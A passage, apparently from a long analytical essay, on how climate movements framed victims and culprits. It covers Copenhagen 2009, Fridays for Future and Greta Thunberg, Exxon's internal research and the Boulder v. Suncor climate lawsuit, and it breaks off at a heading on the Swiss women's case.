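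In these years CAN usually presented warming as a planetary emergency that scientists had established, and the best-known image of the period was a polar bear on melting ice. Climate Justice Now! therefore mainly opposed a scientific frame, and only indirectly opposed appeals to grandchildren. The two overlap, since a scientist's forecast of disaster in 2100 is also about people not yet born. But the quarrel in Copenhagen was mostly about whether to treat warming as a technical problem or as a conflict over power and money, so the change in framing involved more than replacing future victims with present ones.

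### Hadden's study of the network

In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, and tens of thousands of protesters came. The political scientist Jennifer Hadden opens her book *Networks in Contention* with a scene from the protests. After a few protesters broke off to smash windows and spray-paint buildings, the Danish police arrested more than 700 people in one morning. The rest marched on with banners demanding "climate justice now!" and stopped about half a mile from the other activists, who had gathered in front of the conference venue.

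Hadden wanted to explain why organisations with similar worries about the climate behaved so differently. According to *The fracturing of the climate network* (Busby, 2015), she mapped the ties between them, analysed the content of their messages, interviewed leaders and spent hundreds of hours observing them. Her map showed two main coalitions, CAN and Climate Justice Now!, each with a smaller one attached, and little overlap in membership. A few groups, such as Friends of the Earth, had ties to both but were unable or unwilling to mediate.

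Hadden (2015) argues in the book's second chapter, *The Emergence of a Divided Civil Society Network*, that the movement's divisions deepened as more groups joined. Many of the newcomers worked on poverty, development or trade, and brought their own allies and habits of protest.

Hadden's main statistical result is that the more ties a group had in 2008 to organisations that had already used confrontational tactics, the more likely it was to use such tactics itself in 2009. She also tested other explanations, such as exposure to media reports of protests, and Busby thinks she largely ruled them out. The ties may not have caused the tactics, though, because a group already leaning towards protest may seek out partners who protest. Measuring the ties a year before the tactics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

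Busby also finds the category of contention too broad. Greenpeace, which began as a radical group, belonged to the conventional coalition, and CAN's own partners organised a family-friendly march. Counting marches together with property damage obscures how the two sides differed. Their frames do not divide neatly either. Although Greenpeace belonged to CAN, it had endorsed the Bali principles seven years earlier, accepting a programme of ecological debt and corporate liability, at least on paper.

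### What the marchers thought

Hadden studied organisations, whose leaders choose slogans strategically. In *Framing “The Climate Issue”*, Wahlström, Wennerhag and Rootes (2013) surveyed participants in three large demonstrations linked to the summit, in Copenhagen, Brussels and London, and classified the solutions the participants proposed.

About half of the respondents identified with the global justice movement, according to Svensson and Wahlström's later summary. But relatively few proposed radical changes to the system, and the original study found "little evidence of an emerging 'climate justice' frame among rank-and-file protesters". Marchers who were on the far left or identified with the global justice movement were more likely to call for system change or global justice, while those on the centre-left more often recommended changes in individual behaviour.

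This is good evidence against the idea that the whole movement had adopted the climate justice frame by 2009. But the researchers classified remedies, and a marcher who believed that rich countries were wronging Bangladesh might still answer that people should fly less. Svensson and Wahlström mention research by Ketelaars and colleagues that found protesters agree more about the problem than about what to do. A survey asking who suffers and who is to blame might have found more support for climate justice.

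The choice of events also matters. Broad coalitions organised all three demonstrations, and such events tend to attract people with no strong tie to any faction. *Articulating climate justice* (2012) concentrates on activists who spent the week in Copenhagen at an alternative summit, at direct actions and in self-managed spaces where they ate, slept and planned. It describes climate justice as key to how activists there framed their cause and mobilised people. Both findings are probably right about the people they describe, so by 2009 committed organisers used the frame much more than the crowd did.

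### One frame or two wings

Della Porta and Parks's *Framing Processes in the Climate Movement* (2014) traces a development "from climate change to climate justice", in the words of its subtitle. It also describes a division between moderate organisations that continued to work through the UN talks and more radical groups, close to the global justice movement, that rejected market remedies. This division suggests that the justice frame did not simply replace the earlier one. Schlosberg and Collins likewise find grassroots and elite versions of climate justice existing side by side.

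The evidence suggests that, up to 2009, climate justice formed a second wing of the movement rather than replacing the scientific frame. CAN kept its scientific frame, Climate Justice Now! built a separate network, and most marchers belonged fully to neither camp. Climate justice was still the minority position. Its supporters had persuaded a few governments, including those of Bolivia and Venezuela, to use their language, which Busby calls "pretty slim pickings".

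The phrase spread widely only afterwards. Svensson and Wahlström report that by the 2015 Paris summit, the media, governments and traditional environmental organisations, including CAN, had adopted the climate justice frame, though in a form less opposed to the economic system. In *Narrating political opportunities*, de Moor and Wahlström (2019) found that activists preparing for Paris described Copenhagen as a defeat, and that this account shaped their strategy.

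A large organisation could now use "climate justice" to mean mainly that the poor suffer most, without endorsing the strict liability or ecological debt that the Bali coalition had demanded. Mainstream discussion of climate change therefore came to include the victims more easily than those responsible for the harm. Campaigners returned to the question of who should pay in the divestment campaign, the investigations of Exxon and the long negotiations over a loss and damage fund.

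## Young strikers as living members of the future generation

While large organisations were adopting the language of climate justice, the biggest wave of climate protest so far began with an appeal to the future. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old from Stockholm, skipped school to sit outside the Swedish parliament with a sign announcing a strike for the climate. Pupils in other countries copied her, and their protests became Fridays for Future.

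Hansen had spoken on behalf of his grandchildren, but the strikers were young themselves and could say directly what they wanted. Embodiment here means that a speaker belongs to the group whose claim she is making. Someone born in 2003 will turn 77 in 2080, so she is one of the future people whom earlier campaigners could only imagine. Most of the strikers were too young to vote, but they could address a parliament, accuse adults to their faces and appear in newspaper photographs. Some young people also took governments to court.

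Although the young strikers are already alive, most of the damage that a Swedish teenager fears is still decades away. She can make her claim now, even though for the most part she is not yet a victim.

### Thunberg's speeches

In a text explaining her strike, reproduced in *Bijlage 2*, an appendix to a Leiden University thesis, Thunberg complained that Sweden was taking 3.2 years' worth of natural resources from future generations every year. She wrote that "those of us who are part of these future generations" would like it to stop.

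In December 2018, Thunberg spoke at the UN climate talks in Katowice, Poland. According to the text the UNFCCC published, she told delegates that she would celebrate her 75th birthday in 2078, and that if she had children, they might spend the day with her and ask why the delegates had done nothing while there was still time. She was putting to the delegates much the same question that Hansen had feared from his own grandchildren.

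She also told the delegates that she cared about "climate justice and the living planet", and that many people were suffering so that a few, including rich people in countries like hers, could live in luxury. The best-known youth appeal to the future therefore contained much of the climate justice frame from the beginning, and her speeches show no clear shift from one frame to the other.

The tense of her accusation did change. In Katowice she told parents, "you are stealing their future". By April 2019, as the Irish magazine Image reported, she was telling British MPs that her generation's future had already been "sold" so that a few people could make enormous profits. That September, in *Greta Thunberg, 2019 U.N. Climate Action Summit Transcript*, she said, "You have stolen my dreams and my childhood". She now described the theft as complete and the loss as one she had already suffered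 by the age of 16. A healthy Swedish teenager could hardly make a stronger claim to be a present victim. She seems to have recognised that this claim was limited, because she immediately called herself "one of the lucky ones" and said that people elsewhere were dying.

Thunberg also varied whom she blamed. She opened her address to the MPs with "I speak on behalf of future generations", and pointed out that in 2030 she would be 26, like many of the MPs' own children or grandchildren. But Gaulkin (2019) noticed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had begun to take on "new and more specific opponents", in this case Britain's politicians and their energy policies.

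Young strikers could accuse adults as members of the future generation themselves, which gave the future-generations frame the "they" that Gamson thought a movement needed. But "adults" is almost as broad a group as the old "we". When Thunberg named the people who had made money or the government that supported new drilling, she was using the narrower target that climate justice campaigners had chosen twenty years earlier.

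### Turnout in September 2019

More than a million people demonstrated in Germany alone on 20 September 2019, according to Weinz's *Die Klimabewegung ist nicht tot*. That is more than 1% of the country's residents, and far more people than had protested in Copenhagen ten years earlier. *Verortung von Fridays for Future Austria in der Klimagerechtigkeitsbewegung*, Frank's 2024 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, puts the worldwide total for 2019 at several million and describes that year's strikes as the largest global climate protests up to then.

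It is hard to tell how much of this turnout came from the strikers being members of the future generation themselves. Extinction Rebellion, which did not depend on teenage speakers, formed in October 2018 and had groups in about 30 countries by the following April, so something about those months evidently favoured climate protest in general. Adults also joined the September strikes in large numbers, and many of them will not be alive in 2080. Still, the movement drew its largest crowds yet when its most prominent speaker was talking about her stolen future, which counts against the view that appeals to the future can't mobilise people.

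### "Most affected people and areas"

In her April 2019 *Speech at the European Parliament*, Thunberg asked politicians to act as if their house were on fire. Wretched of the Earth, a British collective of activists of colour, used the same image that year in an open letter to Extinction Rebellion. The collective wrote that for many of its members, "the house has been on fire for a long time", and that their communities, especially in the global South, were always the first to face drought, floods, hunger and displacement.

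Frank collects similar complaints about Fridays for Future. One activist objected to a strike placard that joked about an imaginary boyfriend, replying that for many people "the present day is hotter". Floods in Bangladesh and extreme heat in Kuwait were already killing people and driving others from their homes. The critics objected that European pupils had come to represent a harm that other people were already suffering, and that those people could not recognise themselves in the movement. They did not think the strikers were wrong about the future.

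The complaint gained a concrete example in January 2020, when the Associated Press cropped the Ugandan activist Vanessa Nakate out of a photograph taken at Davos, leaving Thunberg and three other white Europeans. An editor made that choice, not the strikers, but a movement that relies on who is seen to represent it is very vulnerable to criticism when someone is left out.

Activists in Fridays for Future began to speak of "most affected people and areas", or MAPA. The term covers more than "the global South", since it can include a poor district or an Indigenous community in a rich country. For the global strike of March 2022, they used the slogan "People Not Profit" and called for reparations to these communities.

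The critics' complaint about the future was easier to meet than their other complaint. Wretched of the Earth also wanted climate groups to oppose what it called the root causes of warming, including capitalism and racism. A movement can invite a speaker from Bangladesh to a rally without adopting her political programme. Members of Extinction Rebellion in Norwich had seen Indigenous representatives speak at the group's London protest in April 2019, but most were still reluctant to add Indigenous groups' demands to their own.

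### How far the groups changed their framing

Research on the strikers and their allies suggests that they changed their account of the victims more consistently than their account of the remedy.

Early on, Fridays for Future presented the victims of climate change as mostly young. Frank, citing surveys of strikers by Neuber, Daniel and Gardner and work by Sommer and colleagues, describes the danger to young people and future generations as characteristic of the movement's framing. Frank then analysed the press releases, tweets and web pages that the Austrian branch published between March 2019 and January 2024. Its activists combined justice between generations with justice between rich and poor, and acknowledged that the global North, including Austria, bore a historical responsibility for warming. In *Giving up is not an option*, David (2026) compared the websites of Fridays for Future,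 Extinction Rebellion and Greenpeace in Austria, Germany and internationally, and added four interviews. All three organisations now describe the crisis as already happening and getting worse. David treats the failure to hold warming to 1.5°C as a key moment in that change, which is consistent with the framing having changed partly because of events and not only because activists chose to change it.

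The groups differed more over whom to blame. Fridays for Future Austria named obstructive federal politicians and large fossil-fuel companies. Extinction Rebellion has a founding principle against blaming and shaming individuals, and the Norwich members largely kept to it.

The evidence on remedies is mixed. Frank found that the Austrian activists demanded climate laws but said too little about root causes or changing the system, and so placed them in the moderate wing of the climate justice movement. From 2022 they used more radical language and tactics, and connected the climate to the energy crisis, Russia's war and threats to democracy. Frank concludes that they were becoming a hybrid of moderate and radical. Fridays for Future Austria fits well within the climate justice frame if the frame only requires blaming rich countries and companies for harm to living people, but not if it also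 requires opposing capitalism.

Extinction Rebellion's members in Norwich were further from embracing climate justice. *How does Extinction Rebellion engage with climate justice?* reports their views on reparations in the summer of 2019. Of the eight members the analysis concentrates on, three rejected reparations because they thought aid was ineffective. The other five thought Britain should pay, but that the group should campaign for it only after winning its existing demands. Seven members did not want the group to discuss social inequality openly, in case it diluted the environmental message. Members heard "climate justice" chanted at protests, but one thought most of the people chanting it did not know what it meant: "It's just a catchy chant for them." The interviews show that counting slogans would overstate how far the shift to climate justice had gone. They can't show what Extinction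 Rebellion as a whole believed, because the ten interviewees were recruited through one another in one mostly white, middle-class branch, and the American branch had demanded reparations that April.

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from Milan, where young delegates met in autumn 2021 ahead of that year's UN summit. For *Framing climate justice at the youth pre-COP*, Parks, Bertuzzi and colleagues surveyed people at a Fridays for Future strike and at a more traditional climate justice march. "System change" was by far the most common kind of solution people proposed at both, though more so at the march. In Copenhagen in 2009, relatively few marchers had proposed anything so radical. The comparison suggests that ordinary protesters' views really had shifted. But "system change" can mean anything from a carbon tax to the end of capitalism, and a counter-summit in one Italian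 city probably attracted unusually committed people.

In David's more recent comparison, Extinction Rebellion calls most explicitly for system change, while Fridays for Future concentrates on demands to politicians. The Norwich interviews suggest nearly the opposite. Extinction Rebellion may have changed since 2019, or its websites may be more radical than its members.

### Rich teenagers, old people and the unborn

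A wealthy 16-year-old in Hamburg will probably live through most of this century, so she has as good a claim against today's adults as anyone else in her generation. But her family can move, insure the house and buy air conditioning, and her comfort depends partly on past emissions. A girl of the same age in the Ganges delta will live through the same years with far less protection, and has already lived through floods. Both have a claim on older generations, but when the question is what rich countries owe poor ones, the girl in Hamburg lives in the country that owes the money. Her own claim is still valid, but she cannot stand in for the other girl. Wretched of the Earth made roughly this point about Europeans, and Thunberg conceded it in her remark about being lucky. At the 2026 UN talks, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Greta Thunberg regresa a la COP31 y alerta por crisis climática*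 (2026), she warned that warming especially threatens young people in the most vulnerable regions, a description that fits the girl in the delta under both frames.

Old people fit the generational frame even less well. Heat kills mainly the elderly, so an 85-year-old who dies in a badly insulated flat in Stuttgart is one of the clearest present victims of warming in Europe. But she has no stake in 2080, and the generational frame puts her among the culprits because she belongs to the generations the strikers accused of stealing the future. The climate justice frame easily includes her, particularly if she is poor.

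People born after 2100 benefit least from having young strikers stand for future generations. Thunberg would be 97 that year, and the oldest strikers will mostly be dead. If a government could hold temperatures down until 2090 by a method that then failed, today's teenagers might reasonably accept it, but someone born in 2120 would suffer. When Thunberg told MPs that she spoke on behalf of future generations, she belonged to the first of them and had appointed herself to represent the rest. Her authority as a member does not extend to those later generations, who still depend on living people to guess at their interests.

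### Youth climate activism in 2026

After a summer of extreme heat, Fridays for Future's German organisers called a national strike for 13 November 2026, during the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. In *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), they began with the 16,000 people who they said had died in Germany's summer heat, then turned to the island states and countries of the global South that had done least to cause the crisis. Under the slogan #PayYourClimateDebt, they demanded that Germany provide the climate finance it had promised. They made this case without mentioning children or later generations.

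Austrian strikers had made a similar appeal in October. News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026) quotes their concern for people who cannot sleep in overheated flats, patients whom hospitals can no longer care for, workers collapsing on building sites, and pupils in classrooms too hot to learn in. Young people were on this list as pupils suffering from the heat that year. Plarre's *Fridays for Future macht mobil* (2026) reports that activists in Berlin insisted that climate protection must not depend on social status.

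Crowds have shrunk sharply. By Weinz's figures, 75,000 people across Germany took part in the strike of September 2024, over 92% fewer than five years earlier. The Austrian organisers estimated that 10,000 marched in Vienna in October 2026. In Hamburg 3,000 came in November, fewer than in earlier years, though Böhm (2026), in *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, noticed a more confrontational tone. Participants there arranged their bodies into letters telling Chancellor Friedrich Merz that he bore responsibility. Turnout fell as the framing moved towards present victims, but a pandemic, a war and an energy crisis also occurred in those years, so the timing alone cannot show that the new framing drove people away. David found that organisers now stress persistence alongside urgency, community and hope, which is understandable because they are asking supporters to carry on after missing the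 target they had marched for.

Thunberg, now 23, came to Antalya for her first UN summit since 2021. Carbon Brief's *Greta Thunberg and global south activists speak at COP* (2026) reports that she called the climate crisis "already here and now" and "a crisis of injustice". She shared the platform with a Nepalese politician whose country had just suffered catastrophic flash floods, a First Nations activist, a campaigner from Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a researcher from Gaza. The war in Gaza had become a source of dispute within the movement. Delegates praised the young activists, but Waxman's *The Climate Generation at COP31* (2026) judged that their demands had achieved little. Governments reached no consensus on stronger climate action. Fridays for Future's *Und Jetzt?* (2026) describes this as the first such failure since 2000 and faults the European Union for offering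 almost no new climate finance.

The strikers of 2019 are growing up, so a movement that relies on young people to represent the future has to keep recruiting younger ones. It also has competition for them from a new German youth movement called "Gen Z regelt" ("Gen Z will sort it out"), which scheduled its own demonstration in Stuttgart for the day after the November strike. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Fridays for Future in Stuttgart* previewed both events under a headline that called the climate strike "also a Gen Z protest".

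## Fossil-fuel companies as culprits and what they knew

The young strikers blamed adults, a group that nobody can sue or boycott. Other campaigners had already been building a case against named culprits, the particular companies or people a campaign holds responsible, as opposed to a broad class such as consumers or the older generation. Bruno, Karliner and Brotsky had named five oil companies in 1999, citing how much carbon their products released. Later campaigners also accused companies of dishonesty. Their charge, called the foreknowledge narrative, is that a company knew its product was dangerous, hid or denied this, and went on selling it.

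The narrative has four parts: knowledge, concealment or denial, continued sale, and harm. It loses much of its force if any of them is missing. An oil company in 1910 sold fuel that warmed the planet, but it didn't know, and most people would call that a misfortune. A company that knows the danger, warns everyone plainly and keeps selling can be criticized, but not for deceit, which makes the narrative harder to use against AI developers that admit their risks. A company that hid a danger but then withdrew the product has stopped adding to the damage. A company whose lies nobody believed behaved badly but may not have hurt anyone.

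That last case shows that the harm part needs a causal step that slogans tend to leave out. For the company's lie to have caused harm through warming, people must have burned more fuel, or governments must have done less about warming, than if the company had been honest.

### McKibben's three numbers and divestment

Bill McKibben, the American writer who co-founded 350.org, argued that the companies' business plans were the problem in "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math", a 2012 Rolling Stone article. The article used three numbers: the limit on warming that governments had endorsed at Copenhagen, the amount of carbon dioxide people could still emit with a reasonable chance of staying below it, and the amount that would come from burning the coal, oil and gas reserves that companies and states already counted as assets. The reserves contained several times more carbon than the limit allowed.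 Governments could therefore meet their target only if companies left much of what they owned unsold, which would make those reserves worthless.

Like Gamson, McKibben thought that a movement needs an enemy. His arithmetic was based on what the companies planned to sell, so it would hold even if their executives had never lied. In that respect his case was stronger than the later one about deception, though perhaps less likely to make people angry.

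The essay launched a campaign to get universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies, modelled on the campaign against investment in apartheid South Africa. Divestment gave students a local target, such as their own college's trustees, and a demand those trustees could meet. Critics usually object that selling shares takes little money from an oil company, since another investor buys them, and that the new owner may care less about the climate. Supporters mostly replied that they wanted to make the industry disreputable, so that politicians would find it harder to take its side. That aim is reasonable, but its success is hard to measure. Divestment also did not apply to the reserves of wholly state-owned companies, which have no shares for a college to sell.

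### What Exxon's scientists told their managers

In 2015, InsideClimate News and a team from Columbia University's journalism school working with the Los Angeles Times published separate investigations of Exxon, based on internal documents and interviews. They reported that the company's scientists had studied carbon dioxide and briefed managers about warming in the 1970s and 1980s, and that Exxon later helped spread public doubt about the same science. Campaigners shortened this to "Exxon knew".

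Exxon accused the reporters of picking out damaging passages and challenged the public to read the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, historians of science then at Harvard, did so, and in a 2017 study they compared the company's internal papers and scientific articles with its "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in the New York Times. They classified each text by whether it acknowledged or doubted that warming was real, human-caused, serious and solvable. Among texts that took a position on the cause, most of the internal and scientific ones acknowledged human responsibility, while most of the advertorials expressed doubt.

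Critics objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they merged only in 1999 and Mobil had placed many of the earlier advertorials. This was a good objection, because a company does not contradict itself by disagreeing with a competitor's research. Supran and Oreskes later analysed the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public. Exxon also points out that it published much of its research in scientific journals, which counts against the claim that it hid the research. Supran and Oreskes answer that very few newspaper readers see those journals, so publishing there did not correct what the company told the public.

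In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf tested how accurate Exxon's forecasts had been. They collected temperature projections from internal documents and papers by Exxon scientists, digitised the graphs and compared them with the warming that followed. A forecast can be wrong just because people emitted more or less than its author assumed, so they also compared predicted and actual warming for a given increase in greenhouse gases. Most of the projections were consistent with what happened and were about as accurate as those of independent academic and government scientists.

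This is strong evidence that Exxon had good information, but weaker evidence of what its executives believed, since managers can receive an accurate forecast and discount it. The comparison with independent scientists makes the company's public doubts look worse, but it also helps Exxon's defense, because the company knew roughly what anyone who read the scientific literature could have known.

Lawsuits may reveal more about what managers thought. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reports that court filings by the Massachusetts attorney general include previously undisclosed documents about ExxonMobil's internal deliberations. Strong documentary evidence does not guarantee a win, though. New York's attorney general took Exxon to trial in 2019 on a narrower charge, that it had misled investors about how it planned for future climate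 rules, and lost.

### Assigning emissions to companies

The Exxon research concerns knowledge and denial. For continued sale and harm, campaigners rely on Carbon Majors, a database begun by the researcher Richard Heede that assigns emissions to the companies and states that produced the fuel. For each producer, the method is roughly as follows:

1. Take the coal, oil and gas it reported producing each year.
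2. Subtract whatever went into products such as plastics and asphalt, which nobody burns.
3. Multiply the rest by the carbon dioxide that each unit releases when somebody burns it.
4. Add emissions from the producer's own operations, including leaks of methane.
5. Add up the years, and give the output of companies it has absorbed to the surviving company.

Suppose a company produces 100 million barrels of oil in a year, 10 million of which become plastics and asphalt. If burning a barrel releases 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the method assigns the company 36 million tonnes for the other 90 million barrels, before counting emissions from its own operations. Nearly all of that carbon dioxide is released when other people burn the fuel.

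As in Bruno and colleagues' comparison, the same tonnes also count toward the emissions of the countries where people burned the oil. A producer-based account helps identify who profited from the fuel, and a consumer-based one helps identify who used it. A court can use Carbon Majors to find what share of the world's fuel a company produced, which suggests what share of a bill it might pay. That share isn't evidence of deceit, since an honest company with the same output would have the same share.

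### Boulder's lawsuit

American states and cities have used these materials together in lawsuits. The lawsuit that has gone furthest in the US Supreme Court began in Colorado in April 2018, when Boulder County, San Miguel County and the City of Boulder sued Exxon and Suncor, a Canadian oil company (City of Boulder, *Colorado Supreme Court Advances Historic Boulder Climate Accountability Case*). San Miguel's claims are now a separate case.

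A local government is a convenient victim for this purpose. It is already paying for the damage, it keeps receipts, and it has lawyers. Boulder wants the companies to share its past and future costs of fighting wildfires, repairing flood damage, coping with drought and fixing buildings. The Colorado Supreme Court's *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025) sets out five claims:

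- Public nuisance: the companies interfered with rights that everyone shares, such as safe travel and the use of parks.
- Private nuisance: they interfered with Boulder's use of its own land.
- Trespass: they caused floodwater, fire, hail and invasive species to enter that land.
- Unjust enrichment: they profited while Boulder bore costs that their products created.
- Civil conspiracy: they acted with others to keep fuel use high while misrepresenting the danger.

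All four parts of the foreknowledge narrative appear in the complaint, though some are much easier to establish than others.

| Part | What Boulder alleges | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The companies knew that burning their fuels would alter the climate | Showing what managers believed, and when |
| Concealment or denial | For decades their advertising misled the public | Showing that it changed what people or governments did |
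| Continued sale | They kept producing and promoting fuel at levels they knew were harmful | Very little, since selling fuel is their business |
| Harm | Fires, floods and drought have cost Boulder millions of dollars | Separating the companies' contribution from everyone else's |

None of the five claims is a fraud claim as such. Boulder uses the deception to argue that the companies behaved wrongfully. But the injuries it describes are physical and reached Boulder through the atmosphere, which gives the companies their best ground for challenging the suit.

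Other plaintiffs have focused more on dishonesty. According to *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, a list kept by the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns for such cases, Hawaii and Maine accuse companies of failing to warn and of breaking consumer protection law, Michigan relies on antitrust law, and a group of Washington homeowners alleges racketeering and fraudulent misrepresentation. Individual victims or their families brought a few of the listed suits, and some suits concern plastics rather than the climate.

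### The Colorado ruling

The companies asked the Colorado courts to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law pre-empts (overrides) the state law on which Boulder relies. The state's supreme court rejected that argument by five votes to two on 12 May 2025.

Federal judges once had their own body of law for pollution that crosses state lines. Justice Richard Gabriel's majority opinion concluded that this law can no longer block Boulder's claims, because Congress replaced it with the Clean Air Act. The majority found that the Act does not block them either. The Act has no clause forbidding such suits, it lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones, and it regulates emitters, whereas Boulder is suing over the production and sale of fuel. The majority also found no foreign policy that the suit would contradict.

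Justice Carlos Samour, in dissent, thought this ignored what the case was about, since the only link between a barrel sold in Texas and a burned hillside in Colorado is the carbon dioxide. A large enough award would also push the companies to sell less, which he considered a form of regulation. The majority replied that a lawsuit doesn't become regulation merely because it affects how an industry behaves, since otherwise companies could escape many ordinary injury claims. Samour would have asked whether the Act authorises Boulder's claims, not whether it forbids them, and he warned of "regulatory chaos" if every municipality could sue. A federal appeals court had taken a similar view when it rejected New York City's suit in 2021, but Hawaii's supreme court allowed Honolulu's to proceed in 2023.

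The Colorado Supreme Court did not decide whether the foreknowledge narrative is true. At this stage, judges assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are correct and ask only whether the law would then allow a claim. The majority expressly gave no opinion on whether Boulder should win. Supran and Oreskes filed a brief in the case with other scholars and two advocacy groups, so they have taken part in a dispute they also study. Other researchers can still check their work against the documents.

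### The argument in Washington

The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court. Howe reports in *Supreme Court agrees to hear case on Colorado dispute over climate change* that the federal government urged the justices to take the case without being asked for its opinion. The justices agreed in February 2026, and also told both sides to address whether the court has the power to hear the case before Colorado's courts have finished with it.

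At the hearing on 5 October 2026, each side tried to define what the case was about. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, described it as an attempt to govern worldwide conduct with state law. He warned that some 90,000 municipalities could make energy policy "by asking juries to impose catastrophic damages on selected fossil-fuel producers" (ABC News, *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*, 2026). Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, said, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers" (Drugmand, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, 2026).

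Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to earlier ones over tobacco and opioids, and asked Shanmugam, "If this is chapter three, were chapters one and two also preempted?" He answered that those suits identified more specific harms and did not involve air or water pollution. But Kagan suggested at one point that Boulder's theory seemed to make the companies responsible for excessive emissions, so Russell's description had not fully persuaded even a sympathetic justice. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited earlier decisions treating interstate pollution as a federal matter.

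Chief Justice John Roberts questioned both sides. He noted that people can already sue someone in another state who throws a rock over the border and hits them, but he expected that a win for Boulder would bring copies of its complaint from every state. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a difficulty for the companies when he asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency's decision earlier in the year to disclaim its authority over greenhouse gases meant that "nobody can sue at all".

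Observers disagreed about which side had done better. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) found a majority sceptical of Boulder, while ABC News found the court divided. *The Supreme Court justices weren't buying some of Big Oil's arguments* (Sanders, 2026), published in an outlet connected with the Center for Climate Integrity, emphasised the justices' doubts about the companies' constitutional theory. These accounts are compatible, because the justices could reject the theory that the Constitution bars such suits and still hold that the Clean Air Act bars them.

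The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December 2026, and Roll Call expects a decision by the end of June 2027. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the remaining eight justices could split evenly. If they do, or if they decide that the Court lacks jurisdiction, Boulder's case would continue in Colorado and might return to the Court later. If they rule that federal law bars the claims, most of the similar suits will be in serious trouble. Kusnetz (2026) counts more than two dozen such suits in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

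### Customers, states and public science

The companies' argument in court is about who should decide. Shanmugam told the justices that political questions belong with the political branches. Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit* reports that the companies' last brief before the hearing warned against letting juries make energy policy. Campaigners reply that this would leave injured communities with no remedy, particularly when the political branches have stopped regulating the emissions. Both sides could be right, since juries are poorly suited to setting energy policy and Congress may never compensate Boulder.

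The foreknowledge narrative also faces three objections that would remain if every court let the suits proceed.

Drivers, airlines and power stations released most of the carbon by burning the fuel, and they benefited from it. Campaigners answer that these customers had few alternatives, partly because the industry worked to delay them. The tobacco comparison helps less here than it seems to, because the smokers who believed the advertisements were the ones who got cancer, while the people deceived about oil are often not the people harmed. A farmer in the Ganges delta, for example, may never have seen an American advertorial, so the deception affected him only through what American drivers bought and what American politicians declined to do.

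It is also hard to say how much would have changed if the companies had been honest. People have kept buying enormous amounts of oil since the danger became common knowledge, which suggests that candid advertising alone would not have cut consumption much. Campaigners can fairly respond that by then governments and households had spent decades building roads, suburbs and power stations that depended on fossil fuels, and that an earlier start would have been cheaper. The deception probably caused some of the damage, but a precise figure is unlikely.

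**States own much of the production.** Suing a state-owned producer such as Aramco would be difficult, because foreign states have broad immunity in American courts. A state company that sells crude oil to refiners also has less reason to advertise to American voters, so the charge of deception fits it less well. Campaigners concentrate on Exxon partly because of its conduct and partly because it is an easier target, with archives in English.

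The usual reply is that a wrongdoer can't escape liability by pointing to others the victim can't sue. That is a good reason to make Exxon pay something, but it doesn't settle how much. Shanmugam's complaint about "selected" producers would be stronger if two companies had to pay for damage that hundreds of producers helped cause.

The basic facts of climate change were public by the time governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. Companies could no longer conceal them, and governments that knew them went on encouraging oil production. Showing that a company "knew" is therefore weaker grounds for blame than the slogan implies. For the later decades, the accusation has to be that companies paid to make people doubt something their own scientists accepted.

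This is a weaker charge than keeping a secret, but still a serious one. Tobacco companies went on disputing the dangers of smoking long after government doctors had published them, and the fact that the dangers were public did not excuse the companies. The foreknowledge narrative is therefore strongest when it relies more on the advertorials than on the confidential memos, even though the memos get most of the attention.

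The narrative can serve living victims or future ones, since a company that misled the public in 1990 may have wronged both a homeowner in Boulder and a child born in 2090. Only the homeowner can bring a nuisance claim today, so the lawsuits shift the narrative towards present damage. The lawsuits also limit the remedy. Boulder answers the charge that it is regulating emissions by stressing that it is not asking a court to stop drilling or enforce emission controls. If it wins, the immediate result will be money for storm drains and fire crews. Emissions would fall only if the awards were large enough to raise fuel prices or deter investors, an outcome the companies warn of and Boulder says it is not seeking.

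## Courts and the demand for identifiable present victims

Boulder could sue Exxon and Suncor because it had fires to fight and could document the costs. Most people who worry about the climate have no comparable losses to show, and courts usually turn them away, however good their science is. Judges decide disputes between particular parties, so before they hear a claim they ask whom the defendant has harmed. Lawyers call the right to bring a case standing. Human rights courts require victim status, meaning that the person bringing a claim must be personally and sufficiently affected by the alleged violation.

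Requiring an identifiable present victim rules out the *actio popularis*, a suit that anyone may bring on the public's behalf, partly for practical reasons. Someone who has lost a house can testify about that loss, but someone who sues for everyone may know little about any particular injury, and nobody chose them as a representative. Judges also worry about taking over the work of parliaments. If any citizen could ask a court to review a country's energy policy, the side that lost a vote could reopen the dispute before judges nobody elected to decide it.

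Courts can hear claims on behalf of people not yet born. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences for themselves and for future generations. Few courts elsewhere have followed it, so lawyers planning a climate case have usually had to start by looking for someone who is suffering now.

### The Swiss women's case

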